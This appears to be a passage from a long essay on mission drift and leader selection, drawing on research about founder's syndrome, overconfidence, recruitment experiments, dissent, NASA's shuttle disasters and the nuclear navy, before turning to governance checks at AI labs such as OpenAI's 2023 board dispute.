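The sociologist David Sills studied the volunteers of the March of Dimes foundation. According to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, his book *The Volunteers* (1957) raised the question of what happens to all that energy and devotion once the job is done. Closing the foundation would have wasted a national network that knew how to raise money and organize people. Wanting to survive was therefore a fairly good reason to look for a new cause, but not a basis for choosing one.

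This change differs from drift because someone made a decision and announced it, so donors and volunteers who disagreed could leave. AI companies that rewrite their missions at least expose the change to the same kind of objection. The polio foundation also had an unusual advantage because everyone could see that the vaccine worked. An organization whose outcome can't be measured never gets such clear evidence that its work is done. Its director can always say that the work is unfinished, and may sincerely believe it, even when the organization continues mainly to keep its staff employed.

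### Founders who will not let go

Founders are the leaders most likely to put a personal stamp on an organization. In the nonprofit world, a founder who keeps too much control is said to have "founder's syndrome." Kislenko and Barr (2025), in *Avoiding founder's syndrome through good governance*, list signs such as centralized decisions, a staff of "yes" people and resistance to planning for a successor. A founder told them that boards normally choose chief executives, "But founders choose boards." Such boards are often more loyal to the founder than to the mission. The Philanthropist's *Dismantling founder's syndrome* (2022) adds that protecting the founder's image can compete with the organization's work.

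According to Carleton University, the guide that Kislenko and Barr wrote on the subject draws on interviews with 34 founders and board members. That is enough to describe the problem but not to show how common it is. In Faunalytics' *Why Did You Quit?*, a former director of an animal charity recalled a founder who constantly changed the strategy and had staff work on personal projects outside the mission. The board refused to meet with the director about it. The Texas Commission on the Arts' *Challenge of Founder's Syndrome* describes the founder of an opera company who agreed to stay for two weeks after her successor arrived. The founder was still coming in every day four months later, when the company's lawyer ordered her off the premises.

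Nonprofit Quarterly's *Rediagnosing Founder's Syndrome* (2013) argues that the label is mostly a stereotype. It identifies only one systematic study of the syndrome in nonprofits, a 2002 Colorado survey by Block and Rosenberg. In that survey, 31% of founder-led organizations had term limits for their boards, compared with 49% of others. Founders may keep friendly boards for longer, but the founder-led organizations also had smaller budgets, and small organizations may have fewer formal rules. Founder-led organizations were more likely to have reviewed their mission in the past year, the opposite of what one would expect if founders never question it.

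Nonprofit Quarterly also suggests that founders can protect a mission. Its example is the Smithsonian Institution, whose board hired Lawrence Small to make it more businesslike. The article dates the Smithsonian's troubles in the 2000s from that decision and suggests that James Smithson, whose bequest created the institution, would have objected had he been alive.

The consulting group Bridgespan conducted the largest study of founders leaving and reported it in Stanford Social Innovation Review. A random sample of 2,000 American nonprofits included 106 where the founder had stepped down, and a separate survey received 538 responses. The board had forced the founder out in 24% of cases, and in 45% the founder stayed on in another role. In the most successful transitions, the founder kept a role and the successor came from inside the organization.

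These findings are more encouraging for founders than the horror stories, but Bridgespan judged success by revenue growth, whether the successor stayed, and the organization's own assessment of its performance. A popular founder who keeps a board seat could easily improve all three by reassuring donors, while preventing anyone from changing an outdated plan. The study therefore cannot show whether the founders who stayed protected the mission or hindered it.

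### Would a skeptic or a believer resist drift better?

A leader's character could plausibly affect drift in two ways. A self-skeptical director might notice drift sooner, because he or she keeps checking whether the work still serves its purpose. A director with firm convictions might resist the pressures that cause drift, for example by turning down a grant with the wrong conditions. Researchers could test both predictions by rating new directors on the two traits and tracking what their organizations did over the next ten years. Nobody appears to have done this. The nearest evidence is that companies with humbler chief executives have fewer incidents of misconduct, but misconduct is much easier to recognize than drift.

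The historical cases give each prediction some support. Yunus fits the second, since he kept lending to the very poor while much of his industry became more commercial. His case also shows that prediction's weakness, because Mersland and Strøm did not find the general drift he feared. Harcourt Morgan's case counts against the second prediction, since his convictions made the TVA's concession easier. The animal charity's founder seems to have been very sure of himself but not committed to the mission.

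One person who worked on the USAID project in South Africa said the team could clearly tell that the training was failing. The targets kept them from changing it, at least until late in the project. So noticing the problem, which skeptics do well, was not enough.

Skeptics may also let a charity drift because they are good at seeing the other side. A funder who wants a charity to change its program usually offers arguments along with the money, and a skeptical director may be persuaded every time. In the tutoring example, a director who compared each year with the last would see a shift of only 5%. To notice that 40% of the work had gone, the director would have to keep the original purpose fixed and compare the current work with it.

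The two predictions conflict less if a leader has conviction about the purpose but is willing to doubt the methods. A director could insist on helping the poorest borrowers and still drop a lending method that fails to reach them. Some conflict remains because the purpose itself can be wrong, as Garfinkel argues about colonizing Mars. A director who questions the purpose could make an open decision about the whole organization, as O'Connor did, instead of changing the purpose a little with each grant.

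Money and structure probably explain more of these cases than character does. USAID had many heads, but an official told Honig that Congress had kept the agency "under siege" for over thirty years. By one estimate, Congress had also decided in advance how USAID must spend almost 75% of its budget. In microfinance, profit and cost per client predicted loan size without any information about who was in charge. However, these studies examined money and structure, not leaders' traits, so they could not have found an effect of character. No one has estimated how much each cause contributes to drift, as researchers have done for company profits.

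A director's character may matter most before the organization comes to depend on a funder. A director with a staff of ten could refuse a large grant from a foundation if it came with awkward conditions. But if the director had already used that foundation's money to double the staff, refusing the next grant would mean laying people off, and even a director with strong convictions might find a reason to accept it.

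## Can an organization select for self-skepticism, and what does selecting for ambition cost?

If a director's character matters most before the organization depends on a funder, the board's best chance to influence that character is when it hires. Ordinary ways of choosing leaders tend to reward confidence, whether or not it is justified. A board can deliberately look for self-skepticism, but there seems to be no good evidence on how well any test detects it in candidates for director. Offering better pay or career prospects doesn't necessarily drive away committed people, though it did in one of three well-known field experiments.

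### Confidence and status

Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012), in *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence*, found that people who overrate themselves gain status in groups. In one study, they asked MBA students which historical names, events and books they recognized from a list that included some invented items. The students who claimed to know the most invented items tended to have higher status in their project groups at the end of the term.

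People who want status also tend to be more overconfident. FORRT's *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* records a successful 2026 replication of another of these studies. The association was 0.19 with the original measure of desire for status and 0.31 with an alternative. A board that uses the job's prestige to attract candidates may therefore get more overconfident ones. But wanting status is not the same as drive, since someone can work tirelessly against malaria without caring who runs the charity.

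Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, found that whether overconfident people lose status once others see their results depends on how they express their confidence. In the first experiment, 444 people chose between a confident and a cautious partner for a task of guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Some participants read what each man had said about his score in a practice round. Others watched videos in which the men talked only about their backgrounds, the confident one with his arms spread over the neighboring chairs and the cautious one looking down and speaking softly. Everyone then learned that both men had scored below average.

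In a later experiment, all participants watched the same videos of two men answering questions on a tablet, one nodding and the other hesitating. Some participants believed the men were doing the practice round, and others believed they were rating products online.

| How the confident man showed his confidence | Chose him before seeing the scores | Chose him afterward |
|---|---|---|
| In words, about his score | 68% | 40% |
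| By posture and voice, while talking about his background | 69% | 67% |
| By manner, apparently during the practice round | 83% | 47% |
| By the same manner, apparently while rating products | 77% | 63% |

Tenney and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. If someone says he beat nearly everyone, a bad score can prove him wrong, but it cannot if he only leans back and speaks firmly, because he has not claimed anything specific.

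Exposing overconfidence therefore takes both a specific claim and a result to compare it with. An organization whose success cannot be measured has no such result for its mission. A director can tell donors outright that the institute's approach is the best way to make AI safer, and that claim will be as hard to disprove as a confident manner. If things go badly, the director can say they would have gone worse without the institute.

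The participants were strangers choosing a partner for a few minutes' work, and people who work together for years may notice more. A board can also ask for claims it will be able to check, such as "the ministry will adopt our testing standard by June" rather than "we are building real influence."

### How promotion contests favor risk-takers

Overconfident people can have an advantage even when a board looks only at results. In *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (2008), Goel and Thakor model managers competing to become chief executive. The board cannot observe their ability directly, so it promotes whoever has the best results. Overconfident managers underestimate the risks of their projects and so take bigger risks. This makes them more likely to get very bad results, but also more likely to get the very good results that lead to promotion.

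Suppose ten equally able managers compete for a promotion that goes to whoever earns the most. Eight careful ones each choose a project that is sure to earn $10 million. Two overconfident ones each choose a project that is equally likely to earn $20 million or nothing. All ten projects are worth the same on average. But 75% of the time at least one of the two gambles pays off, and an overconfident manager gets the promotion, even though only a fifth of the candidates are overconfident.

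Another model, in *Overconfidence and gender gaps in career outcomes*, reaches a similar result because overconfident workers put in more effort. They win promotion more often, but those who win have lower expected ability. Overconfident workers can also discourage their colleagues. *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) provides some evidence from real companies that overconfident executives were more likely to become chief executives where boards were busy or entrenched. It suggests that such boards may mistake luck for skill.

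Organizations that cannot measure their success also hold these contests, and they judge them by whatever they can count. A charity's program head who opens offices in five countries can show growth within a year, while the board may never learn whether the offices did any good. The gamble is even more attractive than in a company, because the failures that matter most to the mission do not show up in the results.

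### What boards prefer

Boards seem to have a different bias, toward interpersonal skill, when they choose among assessed candidates. In *Are CEOs Different?*, Kaplan and Sorensen (2021) analyzed 2,603 executive assessments by ghSMART, the firm whose grades Kaplan had earlier compared with performance. They again found a dimension running from interpersonal skill to execution. Candidates for chief executive leaned toward execution, but those hired leaned less that way than those who were not.

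In the working-paper version, Kaplan and Sorensen (2017) found that moving one standard deviation toward the interpersonal end raised a candidate's chance of being hired as chief executive by 17.9%, while a one-standard-deviation increase in general ability raised it by 24.8%. These increases would raise a 50% chance to about 59% and 62%, respectively.

Execution had predicted success in the earlier study, so Kaplan and Sorensen suggest that boards overweight interpersonal skills. That may be less of a mistake in an organization that has to choose its own direction, since the earlier finding came mostly from buyout companies whose owners had set the goal. Decressin and colleagues found that openness to criticism rose among newly hired chief executives but not among candidates as a whole. Companies may have begun to select for this openness, or for a trait that accompanies it.

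However, boards may simply be choosing people they like. Kaplan and Sorensen report that two senior ghSMART executives advise candidates to work hard at seeming likeable.

Execution seems to matter more for becoming a candidate. Of the executives whom ghSMART assessed for other jobs, slightly over 10% later became chief executives. Scoring one standard deviation higher on execution raised that chance by 16.5%, compared with 13.5% for charisma. If self-skeptical people tend to score lower on these qualities, many will drop out before any board meets them. A board that wants such a person may have to look beyond people who already hold top jobs.

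### Does recruiting for ambition drive out commitment?

Boards may also worry that ambitious applicants will care more about their careers than about the mission. Cicero had a similar concern about public life, where he called ambition a malady but thought it seemed to affect the greatest souls. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) tested the worry about applicants in Zambia, where the government was recruiting two health workers for each of 167 rural communities.

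In some districts, the recruitment posters read, "Want to serve your community?" In others, they advertised the chance to "gain skills and boost your career" and listed promotion to jobs such as nurse and doctor as the main benefit. Once hired, everyone received the same information about careers and trained together for a year. Later differences in their work should therefore reflect who applied and was hired rather than what they had been promised.

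The career posters attracted applicants who were more able on average but less concerned with helping others. But the selection panels hired mostly from the most able applicants, who were as concerned with helping others as the most able applicants in the other districts. Health workers recruited with the career posters made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In their areas, 30% more women gave birth at a health center, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower.

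Ashraf and colleagues explain this by the other jobs applicants could get. Suppose people apply if their concern for the community, scored from 0 to 5, plus the value of the career prospects at least equals the value of their best alternative. More able people have better alternatives. Without career prospects, the most able applicant has an alternative worth 5 and must have the maximum concern of 5. With prospects worth 3, the most able applicant has an alternative worth 8 and still needs a concern of 5. But someone with an alternative worth 4 needs a concern of only 1, instead of 4.

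A panel that hires the ablest applicants therefore gains ability without losing concern, but a panel that hires at random loses some concern. If alternatives are spread evenly from 0 to 10, concern is spread evenly from 0 to 5, and the two are unrelated, the career prospects raise the average applicant's alternative from 1.7 to 2.9 and lower average concern from 3.3 to 2.9.

The Zambian panels could evidently recognize the ability they needed. A board that cannot tell which candidates have good judgment about the organization's direction is closer to hiring at random, at least for that ability, so advertising the job as a career step could lead it to hire someone somewhat less committed.

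The result in Uganda was less encouraging. In a recruitment experiment covering 4,863 potential applicants, *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) varied what women heard about the likely earnings of community health promoters, a job at the nonprofit BRAC that combined selling goods with health work. Higher advertised earnings attracted 36% more applicants, according to BRAC University's summary of the paper. But women took the higher figure as a sign that the job did less for the community, and the most socially motivated, who tended to stay longer and do better work, were less likely to apply.

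In Mexico, by contrast, higher pay attracted applicants with higher IQs and more suitable personalities who were at least as inclined toward public service. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) studied recruitment for a government program in poor municipalities. Some recruitment sites offered 5,000 pesos a month and others 3,750. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* gives the sample as 1,920 people. The higher wage also made people more likely to accept the job. This fits with Chile's hospital reform, which both raised pay and opened up competition.

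Attracting ambitious applicants meant losing committed ones in Uganda but not in Mexico, and in Zambia only among less able applicants. The difference may be partly due to what each offer implied about the job. A charity that advertises for a director to "lead a fast-growing global brand" may put off people who would have answered an advertisement about the children it tutors, even if the salary is the same.

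These experiments recruited people for front-line jobs whose purpose someone else had already set, and the Zambian study had measurable results, such as the number of visits and children's weights. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about who would choose the right direction for an organization. They also compared ambition with concern for others, not with self-skepticism.

### How well can a board detect self-skepticism?

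Psychologists judge a selection method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance. The table gives validity estimates from *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, a 2022 review by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues. The last column shows how often each method would pick the better of two candidates if scores and performance follow bell curves.

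| Method | Validity | Picks the better candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.19 | 56% |

These figures mostly come from ordinary jobs where a supervisor could rate performance. They do not show how well any method detects self-skepticism, or how well it would predict a director's success at a mission whose success cannot be measured.

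Questionnaires are the cheapest method and probably the easiest to fake, since a candidate who wants the job knows how to answer "I often reconsider my beliefs." Nearly all the volunteer forecasters rated themselves as open-minded even with no job at stake, which leaves little room to tell candidates apart. If 20 of 100 candidates are self-skeptical and score highly, and 30 who lack the trait exaggerate enough to match them, only 40% of the high scorers are self-skeptical. An overconfident person may also sincerely believe they are open-minded.

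Asking about past behavior makes self-skepticism harder to fake. A board could go through every job a candidate has held, as the ghSMART interviewers do, and ask when the candidate changed their mind. For example, it could ask which program the candidate closed, what the first sign of trouble was, how long they took to act on it, and who argued against closing it. A candidate may prepare one good story about admitting a mistake, but will find it harder to invent one for each of five jobs.

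Interviewers should also ask why the candidate changed course. A director who dropped a program because a donor disliked it, or who followed whatever the last visitor suggested, was not showing self-skepticism. The board can reduce the influence of charm by agreeing in advance what a good answer contains and scoring each answer before discussing it. ghSMART charged at least $20,000 for an assessment, but a small charity could do much of this itself.

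Former subordinates can check the candidate's stories because they know whether objections changed the plan, while a former board may have seen only the finished version. A 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of reference checks at 0.26, though it did not report references from subordinates separately. Answers to general questions will mostly reflect whether people liked their boss, a problem that also affects ratings of humility. It is better to ask a former deputy to describe one time they thought the plan was wrong, and what the boss did over the following month. The board should find some of these people itself, including some who left, because a candidate's own list will probably omit those who disagreed most.

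Even a good test of self-skepticism might predict judgment poorly. Suppose scores on a structured interview correlate with self-skepticism at 0.42, and self-skepticism correlates with accuracy at about 0.13, as open-minded thinking did among the forecasters. If the scores are related to accuracy only through self-skepticism, the higher-scoring of two candidates would be the more accurate one only about 52% of the time. This is a good reason to test candidates' judgment directly.

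One way to do that is to have finalists forecast events that will happen before the board decides, such as whether a committee will approve a bill. Exaggerating confidence usually worsens a forecaster's score, so this is much harder to fake. The main difficulty is getting enough answers. Suppose one finalist's true average Brier score is 0.05 better than the other's, and the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the questions are independent, the better forecaster would have the better average score about 70% of the time after ten questions, 82% after 30, and 95% after 100. Few boards can get 100 answers during a search, but some candidates may already have public forecasting records.

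A work sample can help test finalists for self-skepticism. The board of a safety research group could give each finalist the group's strategy and a week to write down what would show that it was failing. The board could then supply two new pieces of evidence, one strong and one that sounds impressive but is weak. A self-skeptical candidate should change their mind in response to the strong evidence but not the weak. The test works better if candidates also criticize a plan of their own, since finding flaws in other people's work does not require self-doubt.

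If boards become known for wanting self-skepticism, candidates may learn to say "I could be wrong" convincingly, and a board that doesn't check whether they mean it will reward the performance. The finalist who spent much of the interview on flaws in the organization's plan at least took a risk by criticizing the parts the board liked. The board still needs to find out whether that person has ever abandoned one of their own plans.

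### Drawing the leader by lot

A board could instead reduce the advantage that confident people have in a contest. *How to Prevent Leadership Hubris?* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020) compared competition, lotteries and a combination of the two in a laboratory experiment. In the combined method, a competition produces a shortlist and a lottery picks the leader from it. Leaders selected this way showed less hubris than those who had won by competition alone. A leader who knows that a lottery made the final choice has less reason to treat the job as proof of being better than everyone else.

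A lottery also weakens the reward for gambling. In the earlier example, two overconfident managers out of ten won 75% of the promotions. If the board had picked at random from the four managers with the best results, one of the two would have won 25% of the time, close to their 20% share of the candidates.

The University of Basel used this method in the eighteenth century, when it chose professors by lot from shortlists of three. A modern charity's donors and staff might not follow a director chosen by lot, and strong candidates might refuse to enter the draw. The experiment could not test these reactions, or whether the effect on hubris would last through years in a job.

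A lottery also discards what the board knows about the finalists. If the board can pick the better of two candidates 64% of the time, drawing lots reduces that to 50%, but if it can do so only 52% of the time, it loses very little. A lottery therefore makes the most sense for a board that is confident in its shortlist but has little basis for choosing among the people on it.

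## Can rules and structure supply the doubt that a leader lacks?

There is some evidence that power makes people surer of themselves, so a director chosen for self-skepticism may lose some of it in the job. A board can also set up checks on the director's judgment, for example by appointing a deputy who disagrees with the director or by having outsiders review the strategy. Such checks have worked in some organizations that handle dangerous technology, but a director who dislikes them can often weaken them.

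### What power does to confidence

*Power and Overconfident Decision-making* (Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports five experiments. In one, people wrote about a time when they had power over others or lacked it, then answered six factual questions and bet money on their answers. According to the press release *Does power cloud one's ability to make good decisions?* (2012), those who recalled having power lost money, while the others bet more cautiously and did not lose money. In another experiment, the researchers gave people high- or low-power roles and a made-up score for leadership aptitude. Those in high-power roles again lost more, unless their score made them doubt their competence.

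In an earlier study, Fast asked people to predict the roll of a die and choose who would roll it. Everyone in the high-power group wanted to roll it themselves, compared with 58% of the low-power group (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2008).

These experiments tested how brief feelings of power affect small bets, so they can only suggest what years in charge do to a director. Even if being in charge makes everyone more confident, choosing a director carefully may still help. Suppose one finalist scores 8 out of 10 for self-skepticism and the other scores 5. If the job lowers both scores by two points, the choice matters as much as before. If it pulls both down toward 3, leaving them at 4 and 3.4, the choice matters much less. The experiments do not show which happens.

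Fast advises leaders to gather people who will challenge their ideas, but powerful people tend to think they need this help less. A board therefore has reason to set up checks before a new director starts.

### Hiring two leaders

A board that cannot find one person who is both driven and skeptical could look for two people, since people who are outstanding in one trait are much easier to find than people who are outstanding in both. The driven one could run the programs while the skeptic helped decide which should continue.

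The closest evidence comes from companies with two chief executives. In *Who's in charge here?*, Krause, Priem and Love studied 71 such pairs at listed American firms. Firms with a wider gap in power between the two leaders performed better, up to a point. Once the gap was very large, performance fell as it widened further. This suggests giving a skeptical deputy real authority, such as control of the evaluation budget, but not an equal share of the top job.

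Powerful equals may spend their energy fighting each other. Fortune (2020) describes research in which powerful people who worked together feared losing influence and acted preemptively against one another, which harmed the group's performance. It also describes the struggle between Sanford Weill and John Reed at Citigroup, which ended with Reed's departure.

Gausling is more hopeful about shared leadership, arguing that most of the few existing studies favor it and that Krause and colleagues are the exception. All of this evidence is thin, since fewer than 100 public companies had tried the arrangement in 25 years, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership. Krause and colleagues also compared the leaders' power, not their temperaments. In a company, a driven leader and a skeptical one may eventually settle an argument by looking at sales, but at a policy institute they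 could keep arguing until one of them leaves.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

An easier option is to ask someone at each meeting to play devil's advocate. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that tested this. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and read views attributed to three other people but written in advance by the researchers. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third either agreed as well or argued for a high award. The dissenter's arguments were always the same, but some participants believed the dissenter was sincere and others believed the experimenter had assigned the role.

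Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and facing a devil's advocate seemed mainly to have made them think of more reasons for their original view. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) followed this up by measuring the number and quality of the solutions people produced. Sincere dissent worked better than assigned dissent, whether or not people knew what the devil's advocate really thought.

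Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending to disagree. A sincere dissenter can help even when wrong, because breaking the group's unanimity frees others to speak.

Assigned critics may still be useful when nobody disagrees. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer than groups using dialectical inquiry, a structured debate between opposing plans. The study compared two kinds of staged dissent, so it does not show that either can replace genuine disagreement.

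A staged objection could do harm in an organization that cannot measure its success. The director answers it, feels the plan has passed a test, and never sees a result that shows the plan was wrong. A board would probably do better to make sure some staff really doubt the plan and can bring their doubts to the board without going through the director.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before a program begins, when there are no staff to lay off and no reputation to protect, a director can write down what would count as failure. A safety research group might agree to drop a method if no outside laboratory has used it within 18 months. The condition has to be observable, so it tests only part of the plan.

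Little direct research seems to exist on whether such rules make directors stop. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows how hard it is to set a limit at the last minute. The night before the January 28, 1986, launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F because they worried that cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the booster joints. A NASA manager replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

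Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the temperature at liftoff as 36°F. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

Engineers normally had to prove that a launch was safe, but that night managers in effect asked them to prove that it was unsafe. The engineers had too little data to prove either, so the decision depended on who had to supply the proof. The same is true of a program whose results nobody can see. A stopping rule should therefore end the program on a set date unless someone makes a good case for continuing.

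Organizations can also relax their written limits. The shuttle's design did not allow for O-ring damage, or for insulating foam to break off the fuel tank and hit the spacecraft. When both happened and the shuttles returned safely, NASA reclassified the problems as acceptable risks. In late 2002 it set a deadline for dealing with the foam, then postponed it until after *Columbia*'s next flight. Foam struck *Columbia*'s wing on that flight, and the crew of seven died. A board that adopts a stopping rule should not let the director change it alone.

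### Reviewers with a key

NASA had outside reviewers. After *Challenger*, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and its safety staff still depended on the programs they oversaw for funding. In 1999 another team warned that the shuttle program was using past success to justify greater risks.

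In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" needed for a launch. Suppose each keyholder would wrongly approve 30% of unsafe launches and wrongly block 10% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, all three would approve only 2.7% of unsafe launches, but at least one would block 27% of safe ones. That trade may be worth making for a rocket but not for a training course. The extra keys add much less protection if all three keyholders rely on the same engineers' summary, because their errors are then not independent.

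The Aerospace Corporation, which checks launches for the US Air Force, comes closer to real independence because it has its own engineers and laboratories and faces no pressure over cost or schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports a failure rate of 2.9% for these launches, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The rockets and customers may have differed, so the checks may not explain the whole gap. The reviewers could also see whether each rocket reached orbit, while reviewers of an AI policy institute's strategy may never learn whether their advice was right.

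### Fixed terms and the power to dismiss

A fixed term is useful when nobody can prove that a director has failed, because the director still has to leave when it ends. The director of Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, serves an eight-year term. That is long enough for the director to resist short-term pressure, though there seems to be no study of whether such terms improve decisions.

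A driven leader with powerful friends can outlast a rule meant to remove him. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the program, led it for 34 years. He faced mandatory retirement in 1964 but persuaded one president after another to postpone it until 1982, Time's *Hyman George Rickover* reports. The Atomic Insights blog post *Admiral Rickover's Final Testimony to Congress* says that only the president could fire him, because he also held a civilian post.

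Some AI companies have given boards or trusts the power to dismiss leaders, but a board with that power still has to decide when to use it. The board will notice if the money runs out or the staff revolt, but a popular leader can follow a bad strategy for years without either happening. Replacing the leader may not help much if the organization keeps the same incentives. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that resignations and transfers alone could not solve NASA's problems.

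### High-reliability organizations

Preventing rare disasters, such as reactor accidents, may be the closest parallel to preventing a catastrophe from AI. According to high-reliability theory, good design and management can make up for human error in dangerous work. Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, emphasize the effort this demands from people at every level. According to the rival view, normal accident theory, complex systems will eventually fail however well people run them, and extra safeguards can cause failures by adding complexity.

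The two theories are hard to test against each other. If a nuclear weapon falls from a plane and does not explode, one side can cite the event as a near-disaster and the other as evidence that the safeguards worked. *Interventions and measurements of highly reliable/resilient organization implementations* (Cantu, Tolk and colleagues, 2021) notes that people have asked since 1981 how an organization can know that it is highly reliable. After an official review urged Queensland's mines to adopt high-reliability principles, the Sustainable Minerals Institute's *What do we really know about HROs?* asked what evidence there was that doing so had made anyone safer.

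Researchers who study only organizations with good records also risk survivorship bias. Official descriptions are not much help either. NASA told the Columbia board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that this was not true in practice.

A safe record can mislead. The space shuttle flew 87 missions without a major accident between *Challenger*, on the 25th flight, and *Columbia*, on the 113th. If every flight had a 2 in 113 chance of disaster, 87 safe flights in a row would still happen about 21% of the time. The nuclear navy's record is much stronger evidence. By 2003 it had operated reactors for a combined 5,400 years without a reactor accident. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,800 chance of an accident each year, the chance of such a record would have been only about 5%. A safety group with one program and a ten-year history has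 no comparable evidence.

### Challenger and the nuclear navy

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) says she first assumed that NASA's managers had knowingly broken the rules to launch on time. After studying the agency's records, she found that actions the presidential commission had called violations had complied with NASA's rules. When O-rings first showed damage, engineers judged that the joint could tolerate it. Each safe return then made similar damage seem more normal, a process Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance.

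NASA's reviews confirmed the mistake instead of catching it. At the lowest level, engineers spent whole days arguing over thick packages of charts. At the top level, the discussion covered two pages in ten minutes, and the doubts had disappeared. At Thiokol the night before the launch, only the managers voted. When a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. Vaughan concluded that conformity had caused the disaster.

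Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had objected most strongly, complained that this account made people "sound like puppets". The Columbia board found much the same pattern as Vaughan, but it had recruited her to help, so its agreement is not fully independent.

Rickover's program also had many procedures, but they were better at getting bad news to the top. In a comparison of the two organizations, NASA (2003) reports that the heads of field offices and the main contractors spoke privately with the director at least every two weeks. The relevant technical managers and the program manager all had to agree on critical decisions. If nobody disagreed, managers had to look for objections. Rickover wanted staff to be able to argue for views they opposed, and to put important arguments in writing, where weaknesses are easier to see. The main contractors received a fixed fee with no bonuses, which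 avoided rewarding measurable work at the expense of other work.

Rickover was an unusually driven leader. A biography review published by the Naval Submarine League credits him with high standards and painstaking attention to detail, but adds that he forced people to comply and left little room for trust. He certainly doubted other people's work, but it is harder to tell how much he doubted his own. In 1979 testimony published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, he did say it would be presumptuous to judge the Three Mile Island reactor accident before all the facts were in.

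The checks tested whether the reactors were safe. They could not show whether building nuclear warships was the right goal, just as SpaceX's launches cannot show whether its goal is the right one. In his last appearance before Congress, in 1982, Rickover called the ships "a necessary evil" and said he would "sink them all" if he could.

### When the checks depend on the leader

A driven leader can ignore reviewers, replace them with allies or cut their budget. NASA's shuttle program eliminated more than half of its mandatory inspections, and the Columbia board found one person holding at least three safety jobs. Rickover's system was harder to dismantle after he left, because a presidential order and later laws set its structure.

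Some arithmetic shows why this matters for the board's choice. Suppose a driven leader notices 20% of bad plans and a skeptic notices 60%. A reviewer who has all the evidence and the power to stop a plan catches half of the bad plans that either leader misses. If the reviewer instead depends on the leader to share evidence and listen, the reviewer still catches half under the skeptic, who does both, but only a tenth under the driven leader, who shares very little.

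| Bad plans that go ahead | Driven leader | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 80% | 40% |
| Independent reviewer | 40% | 20% |
| Reviewer who depends on the leader | 72% | 20% |

Structure can substitute for a leader's character when the reviewer is independent, who then makes a driven leader as safe as a skeptic working alone. A dependent reviewer prevents half of a skeptic's mistakes but few of a driven leader's, so this structure works only if the leader is already skeptical.

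The finalist who wants to double the staff is therefore a safer choice if the board, not the director, appoints and pays the reviewers and receives their reports. In a small charity whose founder picked the board, there may be nobody who can insist on this, so the director's own willingness to look for mistakes matters more.

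## What does the record of AI labs and AI governance bodies show?

AI organizations have tried several of these checks, including outside investigators and boards that can dismiss the chief executive. Unlike most of the earlier evidence, their record comes from the kind of organization the board in this example runs. But it covers only a few organizations, and it rarely shows whether a leader's drive, the organization's structure or competition caused what happened.

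In principle, one could tell these explanations apart. If drive were the main problem, companies with more cautious leaders would behave differently under the same pressure. If structure were the main problem, the same leaders would behave differently under different rules. If competition were the main problem, companies would behave much alike whatever their leaders and rules, until their rivals slowed down.

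How much anyone can learn from the record also depends on the type of organization.

| | Visible results | Hidden results |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Revenue, customers, tests run, models withheld | Disasters that safety work prevented |
| Safety nonprofits | Reports, funding, companies that cooperate | Whether companies are safer because of them |
| Government institutes | Evaluations, staff, rules adopted | Harm that evaluations and rules averted |

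AI companies have by far the best feedback, but it is mostly about sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts revenue at Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That was 45% more than in the previous quarter, and he still thought the growth was poor. Nobody could measure progress on the company's mission, the "long-term benefit of humanity", that precisely. Experts say Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

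### The fight over OpenAI's chief executive

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman was back, with a mostly new board.

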